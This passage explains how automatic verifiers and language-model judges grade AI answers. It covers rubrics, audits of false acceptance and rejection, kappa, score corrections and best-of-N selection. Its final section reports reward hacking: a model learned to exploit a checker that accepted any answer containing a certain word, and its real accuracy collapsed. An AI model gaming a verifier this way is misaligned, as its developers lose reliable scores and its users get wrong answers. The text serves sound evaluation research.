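Suppose the question is: "Water runs into a tank through an open tap. The drain is closed, and water has no other way out. Must the level rise? Explain why." The shortest explanation, "the level must rise because the drain is closed", leaves out the open tap. If the tap were closed too, the level would stay the same. A rubric could look like this:

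| Type | Statement or rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The water level in the tank must rise, not just can rise | 5 points |
| Supporting | Water enters the tank through the tap | 1 point |
| Supporting | No water leaves the tank | 1 point |
| Required | The amount of water in the tank therefore grows | 5 points |
| Disqualifying | A false cause for the rise | Score becomes 0 |
| Unforeseen content | Another argument that fits the facts and is enough to prove the rise | Earns the points for the second required statement |

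The supporting facts have low weights because an answer could state both and still conclude that the level stays the same. The disqualifying statement can only remove points, because if avoiding it earned points, an answer that said almost nothing would get some credit. Tkachenko and colleagues remove criteria such as "does not fabricate data" for this reason.

Here are two sample answers:

- Answer A: "Water comes in through the tap and none goes out, so the tank holds more and more. The level must rise because closing the drain makes the tap run faster."
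- Answer B: "Suppose the level didn't rise. Then water would have to leave at least as fast as the tap supplies it. But there is no way out, so the level must rise."

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The level must rise | 5 | 5 |
| Water enters | 1 | 1 |
| No water leaves | 1 | 1 |
| The amount of water grows | 5 | 0 |
| Subtotal | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Disqualifying statement | Yes, the faster tap | No |
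| Unforeseen valid argument | No | Yes, 5 more points |
| Final score | 0 | 12 |

Without the last two rules, Answer A would get full marks despite its false cause, and the sound proof by contradiction would lose almost half its marks. Giving Answer A zero is a judgment call, since its first sentence is a good argument. Zero is defensible because the question asks why the level rises, and Answer A gives a false reason. A teacher who wanted to reward partial understanding might take off a few points instead.

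The rule about unforeseen content makes the rubric fairer but harder to apply. Finding the statement "no water leaves" in an answer is close to matching text, whereas deciding whether a new argument proves the conclusion requires understanding the physics. The rubric's author can reduce this burden by collecting several correct explanations before writing the criteria. When Tkachenko and colleagues had a model derive criteria by comparing responses with one expert's answer, the criteria often required that expert's particular choices.

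### Why stable verdicts can be wrong

Rubricon writes rubrics automatically. A language model drafts five rubrics for a task, and the system keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for whatever the draft missed, partly by generating a poor response designed to pass the current rubric and looking for flaws in that response. Finally, it removes criteria that weak responses pass more often than strong ones, or that an evasive response could pass.

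Tkachenko and colleagues used these rubrics to rank responses from eight models and compared the rankings with those from rubrics written by experts. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. The two kinds of rubric still often differed on which response was better. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review the generated rubrics.

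Even a good rubric needs a reliable grader. One study tested graders separately by comparing language models with experts on more than 3,400 judgements of whether a response met a single expert-written criterion. GPT-5 mini had the highest agreement with the experts, with a κ of 0.58. Larger models did no better, with a κ of 0.58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.56 for GPT-5.2.

When GPT-5 mini repeated its judgements eight times, its verdicts agreed with one another on 97.2% of the criteria. This shows little random variation, but a consistent grader can still be wrong, for example if it misses the false cause in Answer A every time. Averaging several runs of one model therefore removes little of its error when the runs already agree.

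The experts' labels may account for part of the gap. On a subset of 367 criteria, people without the relevant expertise agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time, and GPT-5 mini did so 72.5% of the time. The criteria may have needed expert knowledge, or some may have been ambiguous. Having a second expert label the same responses would help separate these explanations.

### Valid reasoning that differs from the expert's

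Answer B shows how a valid explanation can differ from the one its grader expected. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) measured how often this happens in scientific fact-checking. They used 84 false health claims, each citing a real study that doesn't support it. An expert had explained what was wrong with each claim. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-32B then judged the claims and gave their own explanations.

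A correct verdict alone was weak evidence that a model had reasoned from the study. Every claim was false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. GPT-5 called 74.6% of the claims incorrect when given the full study and detailed instructions, and 84.9% when answering from memory without the study. The other two models also got more verdicts right from memory.

Ghafoor and colleagues therefore broke the explanations behind correct verdicts into separate reasoning paths. Each path links facts from the study to one type of fallacy, such as generalising too hastily. A path matches the expert's if both have the same type of fallacy and their parts have similar meanings. A path that doesn't match can still be valid if the study supports it and it is relevant to the claim and enough to justify the verdict.

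| Reasoning path | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the expert's | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Different but valid | 62.7% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Supported by the study, but not relevant or sufficient enough | 12.0% | 11.0% | 7.2% |
| Not supported by the study | 6.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |

A grader that accepted only the expert's path would have rejected 77% to 87% of the paths that the researchers in this study accepted. In one case about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only to a hasty generalisation. The model's output contained the same objection and a second one, that the claim left out relevant evidence, which the researchers also accepted as valid.

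The shares of valid paths may be too high. One of the researchers checked whether the study supported each path, knowing which model had written it. When this researcher rechecked paths that had failed the initial check, the supported share for Qwen3-32B rose from 49.6% to 81.1%. The same three models that wrote the explanations also judged their relevance and sufficiency. The low match with the experts is uncertain too, because a match required the same fallacy label, and the models agreed only moderately with one another on labels. Even if many of the accepted paths were flawed, a grader that required the expert's path would probably reject a lot of sound reasoning.

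### Short answers and whole proofs

Mathematical proofs are a useful comparison because experts broadly agree on what makes them valid. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested automatic grading of short answers and proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Task | What the grader received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a short answer is right | The correct answer | 98.9% of verdicts correct |
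| Score proofs, then average the scores for each of 14 models | A reference proof and grading guidelines | Correlation with human averages of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones |
| Put a single proof into one of four categories | Only the problem and the proof | At most 54.0% correct |

The last two results differ so much partly because averaging over 30 problems cancels many individual errors, and partly because the grader had more help in one task than the other. The study doesn't separate these effects. A grader that ranks models well may still be unreliable on a single proof.

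One of the problems shows why checking only the final answer isn't enough. The task is to find every strictly increasing function $g$ that takes all real values and satisfies $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. OpenAI's o3 considered only functions of the form $ax + b$, found $g(x) = 5x$, and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 never ruled out other kinds of function, so the proof would earn few points or none.

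Answers to yes-or-no questions are even easier to guess, so Luong and colleagues rewrote these questions to ask for a number. For example, they changed a question about whether a suitable whole number exists to ask for the smallest such number. Qualitative questions usually can't be rewritten this way without changing what they ask, so the explanation has to provide the extra evidence.

The proof grader made errors of both leniency and strictness. It approved a step that inferred B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C. It also gave 0 out of 7 to an unfamiliar geometry proof that a person gave 6. One step of the proof left out a condition, but the condition was easy to add and the rest was complete.

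Newer graders have some of the same problems. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions and planted errors that should lower the grade by a known number of points. Two experts and a range of models then graded 48 of these proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a version of κ that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Agreement between the models and the experts stayed below 0.70 even when the models were given a reference proof and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. The best current models may do better, since those tested include older ones such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

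The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Some disagreement about partial credit is therefore normal, and a benchmark that needs only a pass or fail grade can avoid much of it.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried having a model write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7 and then judge which defence was fairest. Compared with taking the most common of 16 grades, this raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models in this test. The method improved weaker graders more than it raised the best result.

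With several judges, a builder can choose which errors to reduce. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that accepting a proof only if every judge passes it makes acceptances more reliable, while a majority vote accepts more of the correct proofs. The best inexpensive open models did as well as frontier models at pass-or-fail grading, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

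Mathematicians can avoid these problems by writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program check every step, but no such language exists for most explanations of why something happens.

### The dispute over grading steps

The argument for grading steps is that it catches lucky answers, as with o3's function. The main argument against it is that graders may mistake unfamiliar reasoning for wrong reasoning. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested this with equations so simple that a program could determine whether every step was valid. One example is $4x + 7 = 2x - 5$. Most people would start by subtracting $2x$ from both sides, but doubling both sides first is also valid:

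$$8x + 14 = 4x - 10, \qquad 4x = -24, \qquad x = -6$$

Three open models received familiar and unfamiliar solutions. Some solutions were fully correct, and others contained a wrong step but reached the right answer.

| Model | Rejected: valid, familiar | Rejected: valid, unfamiliar | Rejected: wrong step, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% | 73.9% |
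| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% | 84.2% |

All three models rejected most of the unfamiliar solutions, and they rejected valid reasoning slightly more often than reasoning with an error. The last column alone therefore makes them look better at finding errors than they were. A test of a step grader needs valid but unusual solutions as well as wrong ones.

Taking a majority vote over seven responses reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy on the steps of unfamiliar solutions from 54.1% to 31.1%. Voting helps when errors are random, but here the model kept making the same mistake. Training helped in some cases. After training on labelled solutions with explanations, Phi-4-Reasoning accepted 93.6% of the valid unfamiliar solutions and rejected 99.7% of solutions with a wrong step but a right answer. But the training examples used the same six kinds of unusual step as the test, so the model may not have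 learned to judge new ones. These are also small models working on one kind of equation, and stronger models may be much less sensitive to the form of a solution.

Another objection is that a wrong step may not affect the answer. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps in models' traces depend on one another, 79.6% of the wrong steps didn't connect to the final answer. Many came from attempts that the model later abandoned. A verifier that fails any trace with a wrong step would penalise models for trying an idea, noticing the problem and starting again. Luong and colleagues tell their proof grader to ignore abandoned attempts if the submission ends with a complete and correct proof. The same rule makes sense for traces, but the grader then has to work out which steps the conclusion depends on.

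A written trace doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. A model might recognise the tank problem, recall that the level rises, and then write a textbook explanation. The explanation would be valid, but it wouldn't describe what produced the answer. Bourigault treats the traces as statements that users may rely on and doesn't claim that they reveal a model's internal computation.

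Two of Bourigault's experiments suggest that traces affect answers. Claude Opus 4.7 got 73.2% of problems right when it had to write a trace and only 31.4% when it gave just an answer. In the second experiment, commercial models saw a correct trace with one physical fact changed, and they changed their answer 84% of the time. The second experiment shows that models use a trace they are given, but not that their own traces are complete or faithful accounts of their reasoning. The large difference in accuracy in the first also means that asking for a trace changes the behaviour being measured, so the results may not apply to a model that answers directly.

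Whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning matters more for some uses of a verifier than others. A student reading an explanation of a tank with a tap and a drain needs it to be correct, even if the model reached its answer another way. A developer who wants to know whether the model will answer the next tank question correctly needs other evidence, such as its answers when the drain is open, the tap is closed, or both.

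## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

Law checks, answer matchers and rubric graders all make mistakes, and an error rate measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. Builders therefore have to measure their own verifier's false acceptances and false rejections on answers like the ones it will grade.

### Auditing accepted and rejected answers

The basic audit compares a sample of verdicts with expert labels. Suppose a verifier grades 1,000 answers about tanks and gases, accepting 800 and rejecting 200. Experts label 100 random answers from each group. They find that 10 of the accepted answers are wrong and 15 of the rejected ones are right. Scaled up to the full groups, that gives:

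| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Rejected | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepted 80 of the 250 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 32%, and rejected 30 of the 750 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 4%. Only 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, because the model answered correctly 75% of the time.

These estimates are rough. If 10 answers in a sample of 100 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers is about 5.5% to 17.4%. That uncertainty alone means the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 21% to 45%.

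If the experts had labelled only rejected answers, they would have learned that 85% of the rejections were correct, but not that the verifier had accepted 80 wrong answers. They would have found the same 85% whether the verifier had accepted no wrong answers or 400.

An audit of only the rejected answers can still show how far a score might be too low. Kurban and colleagues, who audited the answers their law checks had flagged, give a formula. If a check never misses a violation, the score is too low by the share of answers flagged times the share of flags that are mistaken. Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed half of its diffraction checks, and 22.8% of the diffraction flags in the audit were mistaken, so its true pass rate would be about 61%, or lower if the checks missed any violations.

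The experts should see the two groups mixed together, without the verdicts or the name of the model. At least two of them should label some of the same answers, to show how often experts disagree.

Measuring how often a verifier is wrong also requires a written definition of an error before the work starts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested verifiers that look for fabricated citations in scientific papers. Four of its 14 error types involve a real paper with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. When the researchers counted rejections of these citations as mistakes instead of successes, 16 of the 20 verifier set-ups changed rank and a different one came first. Deciding whether to count "it may rise" as a correct answer to the tank question could have a similar effect.

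### Planting errors

Finding false acceptances by hand is slow when few accepted answers are wrong. A quicker test is to take correct answers and plant errors in them, for example by reversing a direction, dropping a condition or swapping cause and effect. Every altered answer that the verifier accepts is a false acceptance. The test should also include correct answers with unusual wording or reasoning, to check for false rejections.

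The results can depend heavily on the source of the errors. In HALLMARK, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the citations that the researchers had altered by fixed rules, 66% of those that a language model had invented, and 89% of a small set from real papers.

Planted errors can also leave traces that make them too easy to spot. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only surface features, such as the length of each field and the number of authors, and looked nothing up. It caught 47% of the citations that gave wrong details for real papers, while rejecting 4.5% of the valid citations.

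*MAWILE* (2026) describes a related way to test a judge. It first has the judge grade the same items several times, to see how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. It then edits the items, making some changes that should leave the verdict alone and others that should move it in a known direction. Renaming the tank a cistern shouldn't affect the verdict, for example, while changing "rises" to "falls" usually should. This test needs few new expert labels, but it can't show whether the judge's rules are right.

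### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often summarise an audit with Cohen's κ. It has the same form as Scott's π, but it works out chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate instead of their average:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Here $P_o$ is again the observed agreement, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of answers that the two graders accept.

Suppose two graders each see 100 answers. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they split on the other 10, with each grader alone accepting 5. They agree on 90%. But each accepts 90% of the answers, so by chance they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, which makes $P_e$ 0.82:

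$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

If one grader is an expert who is always right and the other is the verifier, 10 answers are wrong and the verifier accepted 5 of them. Its false acceptance rate is 50%, despite the 90% agreement. A κ of 0.44 indicates a problem, but it doesn't show whether the main error is accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones.

κ also changes with the mix of answers. A verifier with error rates of 10% each way has a κ of 0.80 if half the answers are right, and 0.59 if 90% are. Anyone who reports κ should therefore give both error rates too.

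A common target is for a verifier to agree with people as often as people agree with each other. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that decides whether an AI system completed a task on a website. Its κ with human labels reached about 0.7 after 32 experiments, and they report that it meets this target.

A verifier that matches human agreement on one test can still make many errors on another. WebVoyager, an older verifier, matched human agreement in its original test, with a κ of 0.70 on 300 tasks, but accepted at least 45% of the failures on the new benchmark by Rosset and colleagues. They were promoting a rival verifier, and the tasks were different, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a κ from one test will hold on another.

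### How verifier errors change a score

Let $\theta$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $\alpha$ the false acceptance rate and $\beta$ the false rejection rate. The verifier accepts a share $1-\beta$ of the right answers and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, so the measured pass rate is

$$m = \theta(1-\beta) + (1-\theta)\alpha$$

Subtracting the true rate gives the error in the score:

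$$m - \theta = (1-\theta)\alpha - \theta\beta$$

The score is too high by the share of wrong answers times the false acceptance rate, and too low by the share of right answers times the false rejection rate. With a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%, the results are:

| Truly right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 points | 1.5 points | 35.5% |
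| 70% | 3.0 points | 3.5 points | 69.5% |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 4.75 points | 90.75% |

This verifier scores weak models too high and strong models too low. The first two models are really 40 points apart, but their scores are 34 points apart, because every difference is multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$, which is 0.85 here. The scores still rank the models correctly as long as the error rates are the same for all of them.

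The two errors nearly cancel for the model that is right 70% of the time. A verifier can therefore produce an accurate overall score despite many wrong verdicts, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it graded answers about solar cells without the reference.

Kurban and colleagues proved a version of this formula for their physical-consistency rate. It holds exactly for any fixed set of answers. It implies that the score can be too high only if the check accepts some wrong answers, and too low only if it rejects some right ones. The score is off by at most $\alpha + \beta$.

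### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives a correction:

$$\theta = \frac{m - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

After correcting for the verifier's errors, a measured score of 35.5% becomes (0.355 − 0.10)/0.85, or 30%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate the share of people who have a disease from a screening test that makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges and adds confidence intervals.

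The intervals matter because the builder knows the error rates only from a sample. Suppose the 35.5% comes from 1,000 questions, and the error rates were measured on 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The corrected score is then 30%, give or take about 6 points. If the builder knew the error rates exactly, the margin would still be about 3.5 points, so grading more answers without labelling more of them would help only a little.

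For this model, the extra labels should go mainly to wrong answers, because 70% of its answers are wrong. An error in $\alpha$ affects the result in proportion to the share of wrong answers, and an error in $\beta$ in proportion to the share of right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for dividing the labels to shorten the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments on scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the comments in each pair made similar points. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new error rates consistent with the 164 labels.

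Such a small set of labels works poorly if similar pairs are rare. If the model called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. But 3 errors in 94 pairs are consistent with a false acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and over that range the corrected figure falls from 4.5% to below zero.

The correction becomes useless as the verifier approaches guessing, because $1-\alpha-\beta$ approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply at that point. For example, when Qwen3-14B judged answers about solar cells without the reference, $\alpha$ was 45.7% and $\beta$ was 41.1%. Those rates imply a measured score of about 48%, although only 20.4% of the answers were right. With the exact error rates, the formula recovers the 20.4%, but estimating $\alpha$ two percentage points too high gives 6%,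 and two points too low gives 31%.

A judge that never finds a failure is a more extreme case. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI systems handling customer transactions, the judge reported no failures in one batch. The batch may have had none, or the judge may have missed them all, and no formula can distinguish these cases without independent human labels. The study also warns against mixing units, such as using an error rate for single claims to correct a score for whole answers.

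Another method starts from expert labels for the model being scored. Suppose experts label 200 of the model's answers and find that 60% are right. The verifier accepts 66% of those 200 but only 64% of the model's full 5,000 answers, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly easier than the full set. The simplest version of the method subtracts the 2-point difference from 60% and reports 58%. A refined version, PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, scales the adjustment to make the result as precise as possible. This method doesn't need separate error rates, but it needs new labels for every model.

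### When the error rates shift

With the Rogan–Gladen formula, one audit can in principle be used to correct the scores of many models. This works only if the verifier has the same error rates on all of them, which is doubtful because, for example, a newer model may write more persuasive wrong answers. Suppose that this doubles the false acceptance rate from 10% to 20%, while the model is still right only 30% of the time. Its measured score is 42.5%, which the old correction turns into 38%, so the new model seems to have improved by 8 points even though it gets no more answers right.

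Kim and colleagues found large shifts of this kind when they changed the material, the instructions or the date. These are shares of genuine citations that a verifier rejected:

| Verifier | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Papers from 2024–2025 instead of 2021–2023 | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | Biomedical papers instead of machine learning | 41% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | Biomedical papers instead of machine learning | 53% | 97% |
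| GPT-5.1 | Shorter instructions | 58% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same test in September instead of May | 7% | 15% |

The move to biomedical papers made one verifier much better and another much worse, so no single adjustment would have worked for both. Changing the instructions barely changed the models' ranking, which suggests that rankings can be more stable than error rates. The last row shows a risk of using commercial models as judges, since companies can change how a model runs without changing its name.

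A new version of the judge can do even more damage. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, saw its pass rate for factual accuracy fall from 97% to 11% in a day after an upgrade to the model behind the judge. The staff had to investigate before they could attribute the drop to the judge rather than the product.

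A builder should repeat the audit for every field, every new generation of models, and every change to the judge or its instructions. Regularly rerunning the judge on a fixed set of labelled answers will reveal changes in the judge at little cost, but detecting changes in the answers requires fresh labels.

### Rare errors and false alarms

When wrong answers are rare, most of a verifier's rejections can be mistaken even if it rejects few of the right answers. In Kim and colleagues' tests without outside tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 5% of genuine citations and 48% of bad ones. If 2% of 10,000 citations were bad, Gemini would reject about 95 of the 200 bad ones and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones, so only 16% of its rejections would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad citations but rejected 70% of the genuine ones, so under 3% of its rejections would be correct if the same share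 of citations were bad.

MagicSchool uses 21 automatic judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a false claim. On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, and a review found that only 24 (0.6%) were correct. False flags made up less than 8% of the roughly 52,000 verdicts, but they far outnumbered correct flags because real failures were so rare.

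Rohlfs and colleagues chose the best model for each judge, rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear failures counted, and had most of the judges grade each case up to five times, flagging it only if every run failed it. After these changes, 43 of the 88 flags (49%) were right.

The drop in false flags is so large that it is almost certainly real, even though reviewers checked the first set of flags partly with fixed rules and the second set entirely by hand. But the team chose the new settings using the same benchmark, so the judges may do worse on new cases.

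The number of failures the new judges miss is much less certain, because the reviewers checked only flagged cases and nobody has checked the rest. The new judges found at least 19 genuine failures that the first review had not confirmed, so either the old judges or the reviewers had missed them.

Reporting a failure only when every run of a judge catches it makes misses more likely. If a judge catches a failure 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 59% of the time.

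To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 cases with severe, unmistakable failures, and the new judges caught them all. This is reassuring about severe failures but gives little evidence about subtler ones. The team also used these cases to choose the judges' settings, and rejected any version of the most safety-critical judges that missed one. Some judges had only 12 such cases, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

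### Why voting often adds little

Combining several verifiers can reduce errors, but how much depends on whether they fail on the same answers. If three verifiers each misjudge 20% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all fail on the same answers, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1,119 citations. Both were right on 620, both were wrong on 274, and they disagreed on 225. Some overlap is to be expected, since both models reject most genuine citations. But the overlap was larger than their separate error rates would produce by chance:

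| | Both wrong if errors were unrelated | Both wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine citations | About 192 | 244 |
| Bad citations | About 8 | 30 |

Checking with the other model would therefore miss nearly four times as many bad citations as a builder might expect from the two error rates. The models' stated confidence doesn't help find these cases either, since both typically reported 95% whether they were right or wrong.

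The overlap depends on which verifiers a builder combines. Across 12 models, κ averaged 0.54 for pairs that reject citations at similar rates and 0.34 for other pairs. Those figures count shared correct verdicts as well as shared errors, so a builder choosing a panel should measure how often its members are wrong together.

Adding a different kind of verifier can help more than adding another language model. Kim and colleagues also built a program that looks up citations in databases and passes only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together, the program and Sonnet caught 99% of bad citations and rejected 3.7% of genuine ones, while Sonnet alone caught 92% and rejected 16%. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

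Accuracy also depends on how the program and the model share the decision. When GPT-5.1 received the program's findings as advice, it often overruled them. The program alone caught 98.5% of citations with the wrong authors, but GPT-5.1 with the program's advice caught only 47.8%. For a qualitative problem, a law check that finds a clear violation should probably decide the case rather than serve as evidence for a judge to weigh.

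### When people and a program disagree

When a verifier and human graders often disagree, either could be wrong. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) argues that people are less reliable. The paper's system checks explanations that language models write for credit card recommendations. For each claim, the model lists the evidence, names and numbers it uses. A program then checks whether these appear in the output of the software that made the recommendation, and whether the claim cites the right type of evidence.

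Three people judged whether each of 25 claims mentioned only names and numbers in the evidence, without seeing the program's verdicts. Their majority verdict matched the program's on 12 of the 24 claims that could be compared, which is no better than chance (κ = 0.02). Gupta reads this as support for mechanical checking, because the people also disagreed with each other, while the program always gives the same verdict on the same claim.

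Noise among the graders is unlikely to fully explain their disagreement with the program. The graders also disagreed with each other, but κ was 0.35 to 0.70 between pairs of graders, compared with 0.00 to 0.30 between each grader and the program. The program's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate, because a program that rejected everything would also be perfectly consistent.

The individual cases point to faults in the program. It rejected four claims that all three people accepted, mainly because it compared numbers as text. For example, it rejected 6000.0 because the evidence had 6000.00. The models had instructions to copy numbers exactly, so writing 6000.0 broke a rule, but the claim was true. The program also accepted a fifth claim that all three people rejected. The claim's text contained a phrase that wasn't in the evidence, but the model had left its lists of names and numbers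 empty, so the program had nothing to check.

The graders were right about the text of the claims in all five cases. Gupta says these five account for most of the gap, but there were 12 disagreements, which leaves seven unexplained.

Part of the problem is that the people checked the text, while the program checked the lists. Gupta is clear that the program guarantees only that the lists are correct. It may work as intended, but the study is evidence against using it to decide whether an explanation is true.

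A second study gives the program better support. Three people reviewed 25 claims that the program had rejected for citing the wrong type of evidence, and the majority agreed with 22 of the rejections (88%). But the sample contained only rejections, so it can't show how many bad claims the program accepts. κ is also meaningless here, because the program gave every claim in the sample the same verdict, so its agreement with the reviewers can't exceed chance.

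Comparing numbers by value and checking the text as well as the lists would resolve most of the five clear cases. For the other seven, someone would have to recheck each claim to see who was right.

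## What happens when models are optimised against a verifier

An audit measures a verifier's errors on the answers a model ordinarily gives. Developers then use the verifier to pick one answer out of many, or to train the model. Both uses favour any answer that passes, including wrong answers the verifier accepts, so a mistake too rare to show up in the audit can end up in most of the output.

### Many attempts at one question

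Suppose a model makes ten wrong attempts at a question, and a verifier has a 10% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that the verifier rejects all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 65%.

Attempts at the same question are seldom independent. If a model answers "it rises" ten times about the tank with both valves open, and the verifier always treats that answer the same way, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer at least once stays at 10%. If each attempt tests a different weakness, the probability can be higher than the 65% expected from ten independent attempts.

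Collecting more verdicts doesn't help when judges repeat the same errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight judges on competition mathematics. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. A majority vote over nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, slightly more than a single verdict (50.7%). But on the science questions in GPQA, the same vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict.

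Usually some attempts are right. Let $a$ be the share of attempts that are both right and accepted, and $s$ the share that the verifier accepts. If a system makes $N$ attempts and submits a random accepted one, Iyengar shows that the answer is right with probability

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

For a model that is right 20% of the time and a verifier with error rates of 10% each way, $a$ is 0.18 and $s$ is 0.26:

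| Attempts | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% |

Extra attempts can't raise the result above $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are right. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that without false acceptances the limit would be 100%, no matter how many right answers the verifier rejected.

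This example treats all questions as equally hard. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. When right answers are this rare, most of the answers the verifier accepts can be wrong. An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves extra suspicion, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues.

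More attempts can also make things worse when wrong answers do harm. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave a system one point for submitting a correct program, subtracted points for a faulty one that had passed the tests, and gave nothing if no program passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and it was zero for weak models when the penalty was high enough.

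Some systems submit the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one, so their accuracy depends on which answers get the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that extra attempts can lower accuracy if the scores of wrong answers vary widely. In Iyengar's comparison, picking the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on competition mathematics. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from selection with a single judge verdict.

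### Errors that a model can learn

A verifier's mistakes during training can change the model, and the type of mistake matters a lot. If errors are random, right answers still earn more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that training helps as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

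A verifier with a fixed weakness is more dangerous, because a model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. In another experiment in the survey, a checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. A model trained against it reached 0.6% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. An audit of ordinary answers could easily miss such a weakness, because few of them would contain the word.

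*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is only partly reassuring. Its controlled experiments drew new random verifier errors each time a question came up, so the model had no fixed weakness in the verifier to learn.

### Better on a test set, worse in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, evaluated verifiers on a fixed test set and then in training. They collected 8,000 responses to mathematics problems and used GPT-4o to label whether each matched the reference answer. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people (κ of 0.93).

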